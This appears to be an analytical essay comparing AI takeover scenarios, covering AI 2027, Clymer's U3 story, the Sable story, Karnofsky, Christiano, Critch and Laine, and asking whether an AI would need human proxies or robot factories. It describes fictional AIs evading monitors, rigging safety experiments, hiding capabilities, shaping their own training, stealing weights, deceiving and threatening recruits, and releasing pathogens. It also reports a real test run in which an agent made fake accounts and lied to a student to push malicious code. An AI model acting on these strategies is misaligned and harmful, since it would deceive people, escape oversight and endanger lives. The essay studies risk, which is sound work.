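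These results make the lobbyist comparison look modest for private conversation, but they are much weaker evidence about governments. The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger about issues on which they had no decision to make, and none had an adviser to point out what the AI had left out. The AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0 for those who knew less, and officials usually know their subject well. Officials also hear from opponents and civil servants, and they have careers and parties to consider.

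Many people can also obstruct a government's decisions. Changing two minds might be enough to control a ten-member committee, but to hold a national government for 30 months, the AI must also deal with courts, elections, newspapers and any official who can order an investigation. An average shift of 13 points would leave plenty of people unconvinced, and one of them might be able to act. The experiments did not test how a group with different interests reaches a decision when only some of its members have been persuaded.

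The experiments may understate the danger in one respect, because they measured the effect of a few short conversations, while officials in the story talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. If so, the fading that the researchers found would offer little protection.

It is also unclear how much more persuasive a superintelligence would be. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier large-scale experiments in which an AI's persuasiveness depended more on how much factual information its answers contained than on the model's size or whether it tailored its message to the listener. This would suggest that extra intelligence brings only limited gains in persuasion. But the evidence on tailoring is mixed, as another study found that messages written to suit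 a person's psychological profile worked significantly better. Agent-5 would have far more information about the officials it advises than any model in these experiments had about its participants.

AI 2027's claim about lobbyists is most convincing when applied to each request separately. Officials already want to beat China, investors want profits and commanders want better weapons, so Agent-5 mostly encourages people to do what they were already inclined to do. Real lobbyists succeed under similar conditions, but they usually win limited favours in competition with other lobbyists, and they do not gain control of the army. Agent-5 gets much further because its advice is better than anyone else's and officials come to depend on it. State capture therefore depends less on Agent-5's persuasive skill than on whether officials have another source of advice that is as good and does not share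 its interests. In the story they have none, and the only other AI that understands what is happening makes a deal with Agent-5.

### Coups led by people

An AI could also help people capture a state for themselves, and *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could do this with AI loyal to it. Coups usually need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and they can fail when enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do the work of these soldiers and officials and obey only the plotters, such refusals no longer prevent a coup.

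Such a coup does not need physical self-sufficiency, because the plotters are human and want to rule a country that still has farmers, engineers and power-station workers, as existing dictators do. Their AI has to replace only the people who could stop the coup, a far smaller task than replacing everyone who keeps the chips running. AI-controlled weapons and a compliant administration might be enough, and both could exist years before a robot economy that could survive without people.

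Self-sufficiency would matter more for how long the new rulers stayed in power. While they needed human workers, a general strike or a foreign embargo on chip-making equipment could hurt them. With a self-sufficient robot economy, they could ignore both. Kokotajlo made a similar point on 80,000 Hours, saying that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans".

If the AI were secretly misaligned, the plotters would also save it much of the work that Agent-5 does. It would have to win the trust of a few plotters rather than most of a government, and those plotters would already want to remove every check on their power. A commenter discussing *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that a human coup attempt would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power themselves. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use other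 people to control it at the same time.

The same commenter noted that a successful coup would also be some evidence that alignment was working, since the AI would have taken over a country and then handed power to the person who gave the order. The evidence would be weak if the AI still needed human workers, because a misaligned AI would then have good reason to obey the new ruler for a few years and ask for robot factories.

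## Human proxies before robot factories: Clymer's story and the Sable story

In AI 2027, the American and Chinese governments find people to build what the AI needs. An AI that hasn't captured a government, or can't wait for one to act, has to find its own human proxies. U3, the AI in Joshua Clymer's story, and Sable, the AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both hire, deceive and threaten people, and both attack humanity while they still need human labor.

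### Karnofsky's headquarters for AIs

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the general case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He set aside whether AIs would want to fight humanity and asked who would win if they did. He also assumed the AIs were no smarter than people, so that his argument wouldn't depend on a superintelligence inventing something nobody can foresee.

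Karnofsky starts with estimates adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training the first AI able to do any remote worker's job takes 10^30 computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money and rent more chips to run more copies. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, which he thinks would worry anyone.

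Because people could still unplug the servers, the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and build factories without anyone shutting them down. Human allies could rent it in their own names, so the authorities would see only private property. The AIs might recruit these allies by deception or blackmail, or by an honest promise to treat them better once AIs are in charge. The AIs might also hide on a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work, or make a deal with a government. Once the headquarters had enough weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

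Karnofsky thinks a small site could hold a huge population of AIs, but his own figures make that doubtful with present hardware. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, enough for about ten copies. The 10,000 H100s that U3 gathers on the internet would therefore hold about 100,000 copies, as many as a large company has employees. Several hundred million copies would need tens of millions of chips, and collections that large are mostly in large data centres that governments can find. More efficient chips or software would help, and Karnofsky expects the AIs to work on both.

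*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively makes another criticism, that Karnofsky left out the geopolitics of the time and the messiness of real events.

The comparison with another planet is also imperfect because people there would have their own farms and power stations, whereas AIs on Earth depend on ours. Even if humans couldn't shut down the AIs' headquarters, it could still fail for lack of spare parts. If the AIs buy those parts from the world economy, they need that economy to survive the war they are planning. Karnofsky expects the headquarters to build factories and robots, but he doesn't work out how much these would have to produce before the AIs could do without the rest of the world.

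### Clymer's sequence

In Clymer's story, U3 can evade its monitors by March 2026, and it starts by secretly taking command of the data centres of its developer, OpenEye. It estimates that people would need nearly six months to clean the machines, longer than OpenEye would be willing to spend with competitors so close. It also controls the results of safety experiments, so it can make good methods for reading an AI's thoughts look useless and bad ones look promising.

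U3 then stops guarding OpenEye against foreign spies and lets an Israeli informant take a compressed copy of the model. Within months U3 is running in Israeli, Chinese and Russian data centres, and it escapes from a Russian server onto the internet, where it makes money from remote jobs, financial trading and scams.

Some of the money goes into shell companies in biotechnology. They have real employees and boards and full legal status, with an AI playing the chief executive on video calls. U3 puts their laboratories in countries with weak regulation. In Moscow, workers in their twenties wear headsets that show U3 everything they see, and they take its orders through earbuds. The arrangement doesn't seem odd to them because OpenEye's commercial assistant has already made AI-directed labour common. They think they are seeking a cure for Alzheimer's, but they are making pathogens that can kill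 most people and ruin crops.

U3 has little choice but to use people, because humans in the story outnumber robots by a million to one. That works out to about 8,000 robots in the world.

U3 expects the great powers to fight back, so it first arranges for them to use up their weapons on each other. It plants false evidence until Washington believes China is about to invade Taiwan and Beijing believes America is about to strike its AI supply chain. Then it imitates a commander's voice and orders an American warship to fire. In two weeks, both countries fire most of their conventional long-range missiles. U3 had hoped for a nuclear war, but officials are suspicious of how the fighting began and hold back. U3 then releases the pathogens in cities around the world.

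Clymer's dates for these events are inconsistent. The war begins in July 2026, but the pandemic begins in June, "only two weeks after the start of the war". In August, Californians are still getting used to seeing humanoid robots, although most Californians should be hiding in their basements by then. The order of events is still clear. U3 finishes the pathogens, the war starts about two weeks later, and the pandemic starts two weeks after that.

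Before the attack, U3 builds hidden bases on every major continent and stocks them with batteries, chips, excavators, manufacturing equipment and weapons. It also picks criminal groups and cult leaders to recruit, because it can easily manipulate them, and it vaccinates them in advance or sends them protective suits. As the economy collapses, it offers them safety in exchange for work. They set up production lines for simple goods such as radios, cameras, vaccines and more suits. U3 monitors them constantly through cameras and microphones, and anyone who talks of rebellion disappears by the next morning.

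When a fifth of humanity is dead, U3 reveals itself and offers governments vaccines and resistant crops in return for surrender. America and China ignore the offer. Russia tests the samples, finds them genuine and surrenders, and U3's soldiers strap an explosive to the Russian president. America and China then destroy much of Russia's infrastructure with nuclear missiles and fire at U3's suspected bases, many of which are decoys. U3 is outgunned at first, but its production grows while the old armies can no longer find experts to repair or replace their equipment.

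By January 2027 only 3 per cent of the world's people are alive, and U3's soldiers are collecting survivors from attics and ghost towns. Industry recovers under U3's direction, and by 2029 U3 is building nuclear power plants. By 2031 robots outnumber human labourers, and U3 no longer needs its human allies.

In Clymer's story, self-sufficiency comes about five years after the overt takeover, whereas in AI 2027 it comes before the attack. Clymer places the loss of effective control before both events, writing that humanity "has already lost" in early 2026, when U3 controls its developer's data centres and has copies hidden abroad. At that point U3 has no territory and hardly any robots. Everything it does in the next five years depends on people who work for it because they are deceived, frightened or hungry.

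In 2031, U3 could kill all the survivors. It spares them because it still has "a grain of morality" and keeping them alive requires little of it. It builds large glass domes to protect them from the poisoned environment and rising temperatures, and robots help them tend their gardens. Some learn to enjoy life again, but others never do. The survivors had some protection until 2031 because U3 needed their work, but in the domes they depend entirely on its goodwill.

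### Why U3 cannot wait

Unlike the patient AI in AI 2027, U3 is in a hurry because other AIs will catch up with it. OpenEye's closest American competitors are only four months behind, a Chinese company is seven months behind, and U3's software has almost stopped improving.

Some of those rival AIs are loyal to their developers, and one of them, Claudius, accuses U3 of being misaligned. Officials dismiss the charge because lagging companies have an obvious motive to make it. U3 quietly replaces some of its rivals with imitations that share its goals, but judges other data centres too well defended to attack.

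Suppose U3 would have an 80% chance of winning if it attacked this month but only a 75% chance next month, because its rivals would be stronger. Waiting would then leave it worse off even if there were no risk of people discovering the plan. In AI 2027, by contrast, the chance of winning rises with time because the only comparable rival agrees to a merger.

Clymer doesn't explain why U3 never tries to make such a deal. A misaligned rival might accept one, as DeepCent-2 does in AI 2027, but a loyal rival would report the offer. The difference between the two stories therefore depends partly on whether anyone else has aligned an AI. In Clymer's story some developers apparently have, so U3 attacks sooner and more violently. A close race makes U3's position more likely than Agent-5's.

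Rival AIs are also the reason U3 starts a pandemic that could kill the technicians who keep its chips running. U3 would rather take that risk than let its rivals grow stronger.

### The Sable story

Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, also has dangerous rivals, but it deals with them without wrecking the economy. SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, follows the story chapter by chapter. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version, quotes the book on several main steps.

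A company called Galvanic sets Sable to work overnight on hard math problems, using 200,000 GPUs. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers. While solving the problems, it repeats certain thoughts so that the training will strengthen them in all its later copies. It could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but chooses not to because a proof would attract attention. Within days Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies on their networks begin to work together.

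They first steal Sable's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Sable also gets the use of 2,000 GPUs through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted computing time, so one copy can run unmonitored. It can't yet make itself much more intelligent, because more training might change its goals and it doesn't understand itself well enough to redesign itself by hand. Instead, it breaks into Galvanic and substitutes weights of its own design for those of Sable-mini, a smaller model that the company is about to release to the public.

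Millions of people now talk to a model that works for Sable. Over the next two months it befriends lonely people, runs social media accounts through human proxies, influences lobbyists and supplies criminal groups with software. It also earns wages as a remote freelancer, using AI-generated video for job interviews. A human intermediary sets up advanced robots for it in a remote barn. To get biological work done, it bribes researchers, funds questionable laboratories abroad and promotes laboratory automation.

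Three months later, Sable's main worry is that somebody else will build a competing AI. It ruins rivals' training runs, stirs up scandals and introduces subtle flaws into their chips. It can't reach some military laboratories because they aren't connected to the internet. Sable therefore wants to weaken human control without destroying the industry that keeps it running, and it decides on a virus that will let it choose whom to save. It has a deliberately obedient specialist version of itself design the virus.

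The virus escapes from a San Francisco institute, and the authorities arrest a researcher who thought he was making something beneficial. Infected people have what seems to be a mild cold and develop several cancers about a month later. SuperSummary describes a worldwide effort in which Sable-mini studies each patient's genome for an hour and proposes a personal cure. At that rate, curing eight billion people within a month would take about 11 million copies running continuously. Governments and companies devote every GPU in the world to the effort, which leaves none for training a rival to Sable.

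Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead. AI researchers have died in disproportionate numbers because many were at a conference in San Francisco when the virus got out. So many jobs are vacant that all resistance to automation disappears. A year later the cancers return, and new factories turn out humanoid robots to replace the workers who die. Sable transfers the work to machines gradually, with public approval, and needs no army or hidden bases.

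About three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without losing its goals. It quickly becomes superintelligent and builds microscopic factories that make the robots obsolete. It probably kills the remaining humans deliberately, and if it doesn't, the heat from its power plants will. In this story the jump to superintelligence comes after the robots, whereas in AI 2027 it comes before them.

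Unlike U3, Sable never has to announce itself or demand anyone's surrender. People go on maintaining the power stations and chip factories because they are trying to save one another. This solves the problem of human labour more cleverly than U3's plan does, but it requires very precise control. The virus has to kill slowly enough for industry to keep working and fast enough to clear the way for robots. Sable controls the pace largely through its medicine, and that works only as long as no one finds another treatment or stops trusting Sable.

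The two writers don't defend the story at this level of detail. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, explains that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events because a faster one would have felt less plausible to readers. They consider it entirely plausible that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that the story would then have gone straight from the overnight run to superintelligence. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on human proxies, although Clymer's U3 cannot do without them.

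*Why did you pick this setup?*, on If Anyone Builds It, describes other ways the Sable story could have begun. In one, there is no breakthrough, but AI spreads through more and more of the economy until, one ordinary Tuesday, the AIs could cut people out by coordinating. If Anyone Builds It describes the ending differently, as an "actual best guess according to what's physically possible".

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that blocking the methods in the story would help for long. If Anyone Builds It's *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* considers a world with secure computer networks and strict controls on the laboratories that make DNA. They expect a rogue superintelligence to find another way in, perhaps by starting a religion or buying robots to build a secret laboratory. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to defeat Sable by fixing one weakness. But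 these are ways of getting people or robots to act, and few of them would help an AI replace its chips after a collapse. However the AI started a pandemic, it would face the same shortage of technicians afterward.

For its video, AI in Context changed Sable to resemble existing models more closely. Its version reasons in words and runs as many separate copies instead of one mind spread over 200,000 GPUs. The makers wanted to show that a risky scenario might need only more capable versions of current technology.

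### The agent that argued with a student

In July 2026 an AI agent did try to use real people as its proxies, on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disclosed the case in August. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

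In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source program. It had mistakenly concluded that the program's developer was connected with the computer it was supposed to break into. Anyone could suggest a change to the program, but only a maintainer, someone in charge of it, could approve one. According to Scientific American, the agent researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities and used them to press for approval.

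Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malicious code and posted a warning. The agent replied that the code was harmless, then made a second account to agree with the first. Constantin (2026) quotes one of its replies in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*: "I don't think your warning is fair". Demir describes the incident in Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student*.

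SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Demir began to doubt his own conclusion. He then ran the code on an isolated system, with another copy of Claude helping him assess it, and found that he had been right. The maintainer refused the change. Demir thought he had been arguing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

Anthropic published its own assessment in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs and called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

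AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards against misuse, and it acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled their behaviour. Justin Beals, who runs a security company, said in SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests* that companies don't deploy these systems in that way. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes on his weblog, treats it as uncertain whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people.

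The case supports one assumption in both stories. Nobody told the agent to recruit anyone, but when it needed something only a person could give, it invented other people to try to get it. Its targets couldn't tell it was an AI. This makes the deception in Clymer's scene with a chief executive on a video call easier to believe.

It is weaker evidence about whether recruitment would succeed. AISI reports that all the attempts failed, but the targets were open-source maintainers, who know that strangers may send them harmful code and who could check the agent's claims in a few hours. A laboratory worker in Moscow on a regular salary has less reason to check and may not know how. Hiring someone for an apparently lawful job is much easier than persuading a wary programmer to approve suspicious code.

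Each person the AI recruits could also expose it. Suppose it employs 500 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of noticing something and raising a credible alarm. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 per cent. If each person's chance is only 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one alarm is still about 39 per cent. Clymer's U3 runs several laboratories and builds bases on every major continent, so either its workers must be very unobservant or the authorities must ignore their warnings.

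### Whether the machines would outlast the collapse

The most serious objection to Clymer's story concerns what happens after the recruiting works and the attack succeeds. The programmer geohot (2026) wrote in *A Mutating AI Powered Virus* that if all the humans died today, all the machines would stop working soon afterwards. Machines can't repair failed power stations, let alone run chip factories and their supply chains.

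One sceptical estimate is that electricity grids would start to collapse within days, that an AI relying on them would lose power within two weeks, and that its robots would stop working within weeks or months. On this view, any blow severe enough to disempower humanity would also end the trade that supplies the AI with parts. An AI that had not already automated the economy would then need at least 300 to 3,000 years to get robot production going properly, because it would have little computing power left and the most accessible resources would be gone.

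People who think an AI could recover offer a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth suddenly dies, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, the AI gains another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from scavenged parts. Solar panels last about 30 years, and chips can last for decades if kept cool and free of dust. Ordinary houses contain usable chips, and data centres contain far more. The robots could be crude, since even a $20,000 machine made by students can cook and vacuum under remote control.

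Eventually the AI would have to make new chips. Defenders of the scenario think it could use simpler methods than today's industry, which chose its machines to keep costs low. Electron-beam lithography, for example, draws very fine patterns on a chip with much simpler equipment than the leading factories use. It is far too slow to be profitable, but an AI that didn't need to make a profit could fill warehouses with millions of these machines. Recovery might take a long time, but nobody would be left to interrupt it.

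The two sides are partly talking about different machines. If the AI runs on off-grid solar panels, the two-week limit disappears and the sceptical case becomes an argument about speed. Much then depends on how many chips the AI needs, because an AI that matches a human on a single chip can keep running on what it scavenges, while one that needs a whole data centre can't.

U3 is somewhere in between. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts. A 400-watt rooftop panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so U3 would need about 100,000 panels, plus batteries. That is only a medium-sized solar farm, but satellites could see it, and U3's enemies still have missiles that could destroy it. U3 also does most of its heavy thinking in OpenEye's data centres, and Clymer doesn't describe what happens to them when the technicians die and the grid fails. U3 may therefore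 be much less capable when it has to rebuild the world's industry than it was when it planned the attack.

The argument that the AI has plenty of time doesn't apply well to U3 either. Everyone is dead in the thought experiment, but in Clymer's story the surviving armies bombard U3's bases and some rival AIs may also have survived, so U3 has to recover faster than its enemies.

U3 has more to work with than two robots, because it stocked its bases in advance and it has people. The surviving 3 per cent of the world's population is about 240 million, several times the tens of millions that Cotra guesses AI needs today. A commenter on Clymer's post still thought this was too few to maintain the industrial complexes an AI requires. Who survives matters more than how many. If the pandemic killed at random, a chip factory with 1,000 engineers would have about 30 left, scattered and hungry. U3 could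 have protected the other 970 in advance, but it gave its vaccines to criminals and cult leaders because they were easy to control.

The date of 2031 is therefore hard to defend. Existing chips might well last until then, so U3 could plausibly keep running. To do without people, it would also have to restart the chip industry, which Lee thinks could take humanity decades. Clymer's robots outnumber human labourers by that year, but so few labourers are left that this doesn't show the robots can do all the work.

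Sable avoids most of these problems because it never lets industry stop. In the story, every surviving government tries to hold supply chains together and robots fill the gaps, which addresses an objection a sceptic could raise, that modern supply chains are too fragile to survive the loss of even a tenth of the workforce. Sable's plan then depends on whether factories can produce capable robots as fast as people die.

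An AI that believed the sceptical estimates, and had no rival close behind it, would do better to let people build the robots first.

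## Robot factories before any takeover

People might build the robots for their own reasons. Companies want lower costs, and governments want factories and armies that don't depend on foreign suppliers, so both have reason to replace human workers with machines. Several writers describe futures in which this continues, without any AI having to plan it, until the robot economy is physically self-sufficient, while people still nominally own and govern it. In AI 2027, by contrast, a misaligned AI is already advising the government when the robot factories are being built.

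If robot factories come before the takeover, an AI that later turns on people doesn't have to keep its chips running through a collapse, which is the weakest part of Clymer's story. But it is hard to say when people lost control, because they give it up through thousands of ordinary business decisions.

### Christiano's slow failure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published *What failure looks like* in 2019. He thought disaster would probably not come from a single powerful AI taking its makers by surprise.

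Christiano starts from the fact that machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly. A police force could use AI to reduce reported crime by trying many tactics and keeping the ones that work, but some of those tactics would only discourage people from reporting crimes. He expects this gap between measured and actual results to widen everywhere as AI makes more of society's decisions. In his scenario, companies profit by manipulating customers, and investors who try to change the world are surrounded by advisers who deceive them about the results. Even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong, because people do get richer for a while. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

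Some AI systems may also come to seek influence for its own sake. Training wouldn't remove them, since doing a job well is a good way to gain influence. At first they have good reason to stay useful. Once society depends too heavily on automation to recover from many systems failing together, they have more to gain from a breakdown than from good behaviour. A war or a serious cyberattack might trigger the breakdown. Christiano also allows for a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and the automated forces ignore it.

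Christiano doesn't say who builds the robots or when human labour stops being necessary. A commenter on his post thought it misled readers into picturing a world without robot armies, when the AIs would need enough military force to overcome humanity. The AIs would also need machines to maintain their power supply, or the breakdown would destroy them too. So in this story they must become self-sufficient before the breakdown, most likely through automation that people have already paid for.

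Society loses effective control when it could no longer recover from a mass failure of its automated systems. Nobody could observe that moment, because it depends on how people would cope with something that hasn't happened yet. Christiano expects that people may never agree that things have gone wrong. Good safety work could even remove the warning, since engineers who promptly fix every small failure may never see a medium-sized one. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Christiano said that if people delegate their work to 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the workers could stop them from taking it back.

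### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gave a fuller account of the economics in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his scenario, competing software companies sell an AI assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Businesses that don't use it fall behind because their competitors make deals faster. Before long, highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade mostly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web, and it can operate without supplies from outside companies. Within a few years, most of its companies have replaced all their workers and given them very generous retirement packages.

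Goods become cheap and plentiful. In one version, the companies stop using banks because banks are too slow, so regulators have no paper trail. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries must do the same or lose influence. Competition law doesn't help because it is based on harm to consumers, who appear to be doing well. By the time people are certain that the companies are working against them, a shutdown would mean civil war with the companies and everyone who depends on them. The machines eventually use up or ruin something that people need but the machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water or oxygen.

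Critch tells the story once with managers automated first and once with engineers first, and both versions end the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Competition likewise keeps companies moving towards automation, so if one company were shut down or one AI corrected, the others would continue.

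The extinction at the end of the scenario is harder to explain than the automation. An AI manager that did what its shareholders wanted would not use up the air they breathe. Critch's partial answer is that the companies' real objectives are an opaque product of training, but that is ordinary misalignment, which competition didn't cause. In a version with obedient managers, each board might tell its AI to consult it less often, because consultation slows the company down and rivals have already cut back on it. Every board would prefer a general slowdown, but none can arrange one. This could explain why people's wishes shape fewer and fewer decisions, but it explains extinction less well, because AI managers that still cared about their shareholders would have good reason to agree to protect the oxygen supply.

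### The last repair crew

An invented example shows how a company could reach this point one sensible step at a time. Suppose two rivals mine copper and make it into cable. In both supply chains, robots do everything except repair the mine's machinery, for which each company employs a crew of 200 people. Each company has annual sales of $400 million and costs of $380 million, including $20 million for the crew.

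The first company leases robots to do its repairs for $12 million a year. It uses the $8 million it saves to cut its prices by 2 per cent and starts to win customers. Its rival has to match the price cut, which reduces the rival's profit from $20 million to $12 million. The rival then replaces its own crew with robots, and its profit returns to $20 million. This is no more than it made before either company automated, but its profit would have stayed 40 per cent lower if it had kept its crew.

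This all happens in the open. The companies tell their investors, the local newspaper reports the redundancies, and the union protests. A safety inspector welcomes having fewer people in dangerous tunnels. The AI that runs the robots is doing what its owners asked, so a test for misalignment would find nothing. A minister could forbid the change to save 400 jobs, but that would make cable more expensive, and foreign mines might take the business anyway.

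Before robots replaced the miners, either crew could have stopped its mine by walking out, but now no group of workers can. A company could keep its old crew on standby in case the robots had to be switched off, but that would cost $20 million a year, its entire profit. For a few years the former workers could return in an emergency. Later they will have retired or forgotten the work, and the next mine may have no lighting or ventilation because nobody expects a person to enter it.

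The economy is not yet self-sufficient, because other companies still employ people to run power stations and make spare parts. Each company will face the same choice about whether to replace its workers. The last will have no better commercial reason to refuse than the first, and it will save a modest amount by going ahead. Unless somebody maps where the economy still depends on people, as Cotra wants, nobody will know that this company was the last to need them.

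### When states no longer need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to the other institutions that people rely on. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill those roles more cheaply, these institutions get little in return for serving people. The paper concludes that this could lead to an existential catastrophe through incremental progress, without a single transformative advance or an openly hostile AI. Because the account is about incentives, it doesn't depend on a particular date or factory owner.

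*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of the process, in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford to survive. Governments could interrupt that sequence by giving people money, though in Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025), many people get support and still lose their influence.

In Laine's scenario, engineers learn to control the goals of AI systems in time. Intelligence becomes so cheap by about 2027 that the best business opportunities are in robots and other ways for AI to act on the physical world. OpenAI delivers about 15,000 household robots in 2029. In 2033 manufacturers ship about 40 million humanoid robots, and the most advanced factories make them without human workers. By 2034 robots can in principle do all construction, farm work, plumbing, machinery repair and electrical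 utility work. America has also nearly completed its plan to make all its own chips, so physical self-sufficiency arrives at about this time. Energy, materials, land and regulation still limit the number of robots, rather than a shortage of human workers.

In the scenario, the EU responds in 2028 by requiring human involvement in many corporate and government tasks. Employees end up approving whatever the AI recommends, and their employers have to compete with companies that have no such employees. In 2033 the United States bars robot companies from selling everyday services directly to consumers. Local people own the robots instead. For example, a man in Prescott, Arizona, can take out a government loan, buy ten plumbing robots and live on what they earn. Licences soon go to whoever has the best connections and the most money, and only a small fraction of the population owns anything that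 matters to the economy.

In one scenario, American and Chinese security officials around 2030 worry less about an engineered pandemic than they otherwise would, because their increasingly robotic armies and economies could survive the death of most of the population. North Korea lets many of its citizens starve. This shakes the Chinese Communist Party, which, after an internal struggle, commits to keeping at least one billion Han Chinese alive at a comfortable standard of living.

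By 2040 AIs make almost every important decision. The machines' legal owners see their wealth rising, so they have no reason to stop a process they no longer understand. Laine doesn't say when people lost control, and different groups lose it at different times. An American president can still order the overthrow of a foreign government in 2036, but most citizens have lost their bargaining power by then. A few years later, people probably couldn't dismantle the AI bureaucracies if they tried.

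People might still live well, but their wealth would depend on the discretion of governments that no longer need them. In Laine's scenario, world manufacturing output rises more than a thousandfold between 2025 and 2040, and he thinks governments would struggle to spend more than 1 per cent of their resources on humans. One per cent of that output would be more than ten times everything the world manufactured in 2025. Americans in the story are mostly comfortable, although billions of people elsewhere are not.

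### Extinction that nobody intended

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible human extinctions by who, if anyone, intended them. In its scenario where no one intends extinction, general-purpose humanoid robots become commonplace from 2027 and make up about 2 per cent of the human-shaped figures in big cities. In a city of eight million people, that would be about 160,000 robots, more than ten times as many as OpenAI delivers in 2029 in Laine's scenario. The date looks far too early, since 2027 is less than three months away, but the same sequence could begin later.

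Many people befriend the robots and come to think of them as an enslaved race, so one country after another gives them legal rights. In 2030 unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They pledge their earnings to charity, with small dividends for their creators and supporters, and quickly take over almost all the remaining work. People become a minority of consumers and then of voters. Solar panels and other machine infrastructure become more profitable than crops, the world abandons agriculture, and most people starve within a few years. When some people rebel, the robots kill them as pests.

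This scenario comes closest to giving a date that outsiders could recognise. Robots become the majority of voters some time after 2030, and electoral officials could count the voters and announce when this had happened. The change would be public and legal, and voters could in principle refuse it until then.

Critch and Tsimerman also describe two scenarios in which self-sufficiency leads people to kill. In both, the factories are ready before the violence starts, and the people who own or govern the factories start it. In the first, private robot fleets can mine and manufacture everything they need to make more robots by 2029. Governments feel threatened, employees become more loyal to their companies than to their countries, and the dispute turns into civil war. One company releases a pathogen to save itself, and most of humanity dies. In the second, countries automate their industries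 and need less foreign trade, which removes one of their reasons for keeping the peace. Automated defences then turn small border violations into a world war.

| Scenario | Who owns the factories | When people's labour stops being needed | When people lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Unstated; investors own companies on paper | Unstated, but before a general breakdown | When society could no longer recover from a mass failure of automation |
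| Critch | Automated companies with human boards | A few years after the software spreads | Before people understand what the companies are doing |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No particular owner | Gradually | No single date |
| Laine | Companies and wealthy people, under American or Chinese power | About 2034 | Gradually, and mostly by 2040 |
| Critch and Tsimerman, unintended case | Mostly robots with legal rights | Soon after 2030 | When robots outnumber human voters, if not earlier |

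Robots also spread through industry in other writers' scenarios. In *Android Dreams*, an American company trains robots to sort packages, and by 2026 an AI-controlled robot has replaced a human worker for the first time. A fictional news report in the South African newspaper *Business Day* (2026) describes robots building robots by 2029 with little human involvement. Another *Business Day* piece describes an imagined tax on robot labour that pays for everything people need.

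### Would years of warning be enough?

The main objection to these scenarios, illustrated by the robot tax, is that gradual, visible change gives people years to vote for taxes, ownership rules or limits on automation. In Laine's scenario, robots go from a novelty to most of the workforce between 2028 and 2036, a period that includes three US presidential elections. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* warns that many people underestimate how strongly society may resist such changes. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If mass unemployment brought strikes or a financial crisis, investors might stop paying for new robots long before the economy could run without people.

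Nor do people obviously need jobs to have political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes.

The usual reply is that voting, law and ownership rest on human labour. A government that wanted to abolish pensions would need officials and police to enforce the decision, and they all expect to grow old. Obedient machines would remove that obstacle, as in an AI-enabled coup, and an election would then matter only as long as whoever was in charge respected the result. Shares, too, are worth only what courts and police will enforce.

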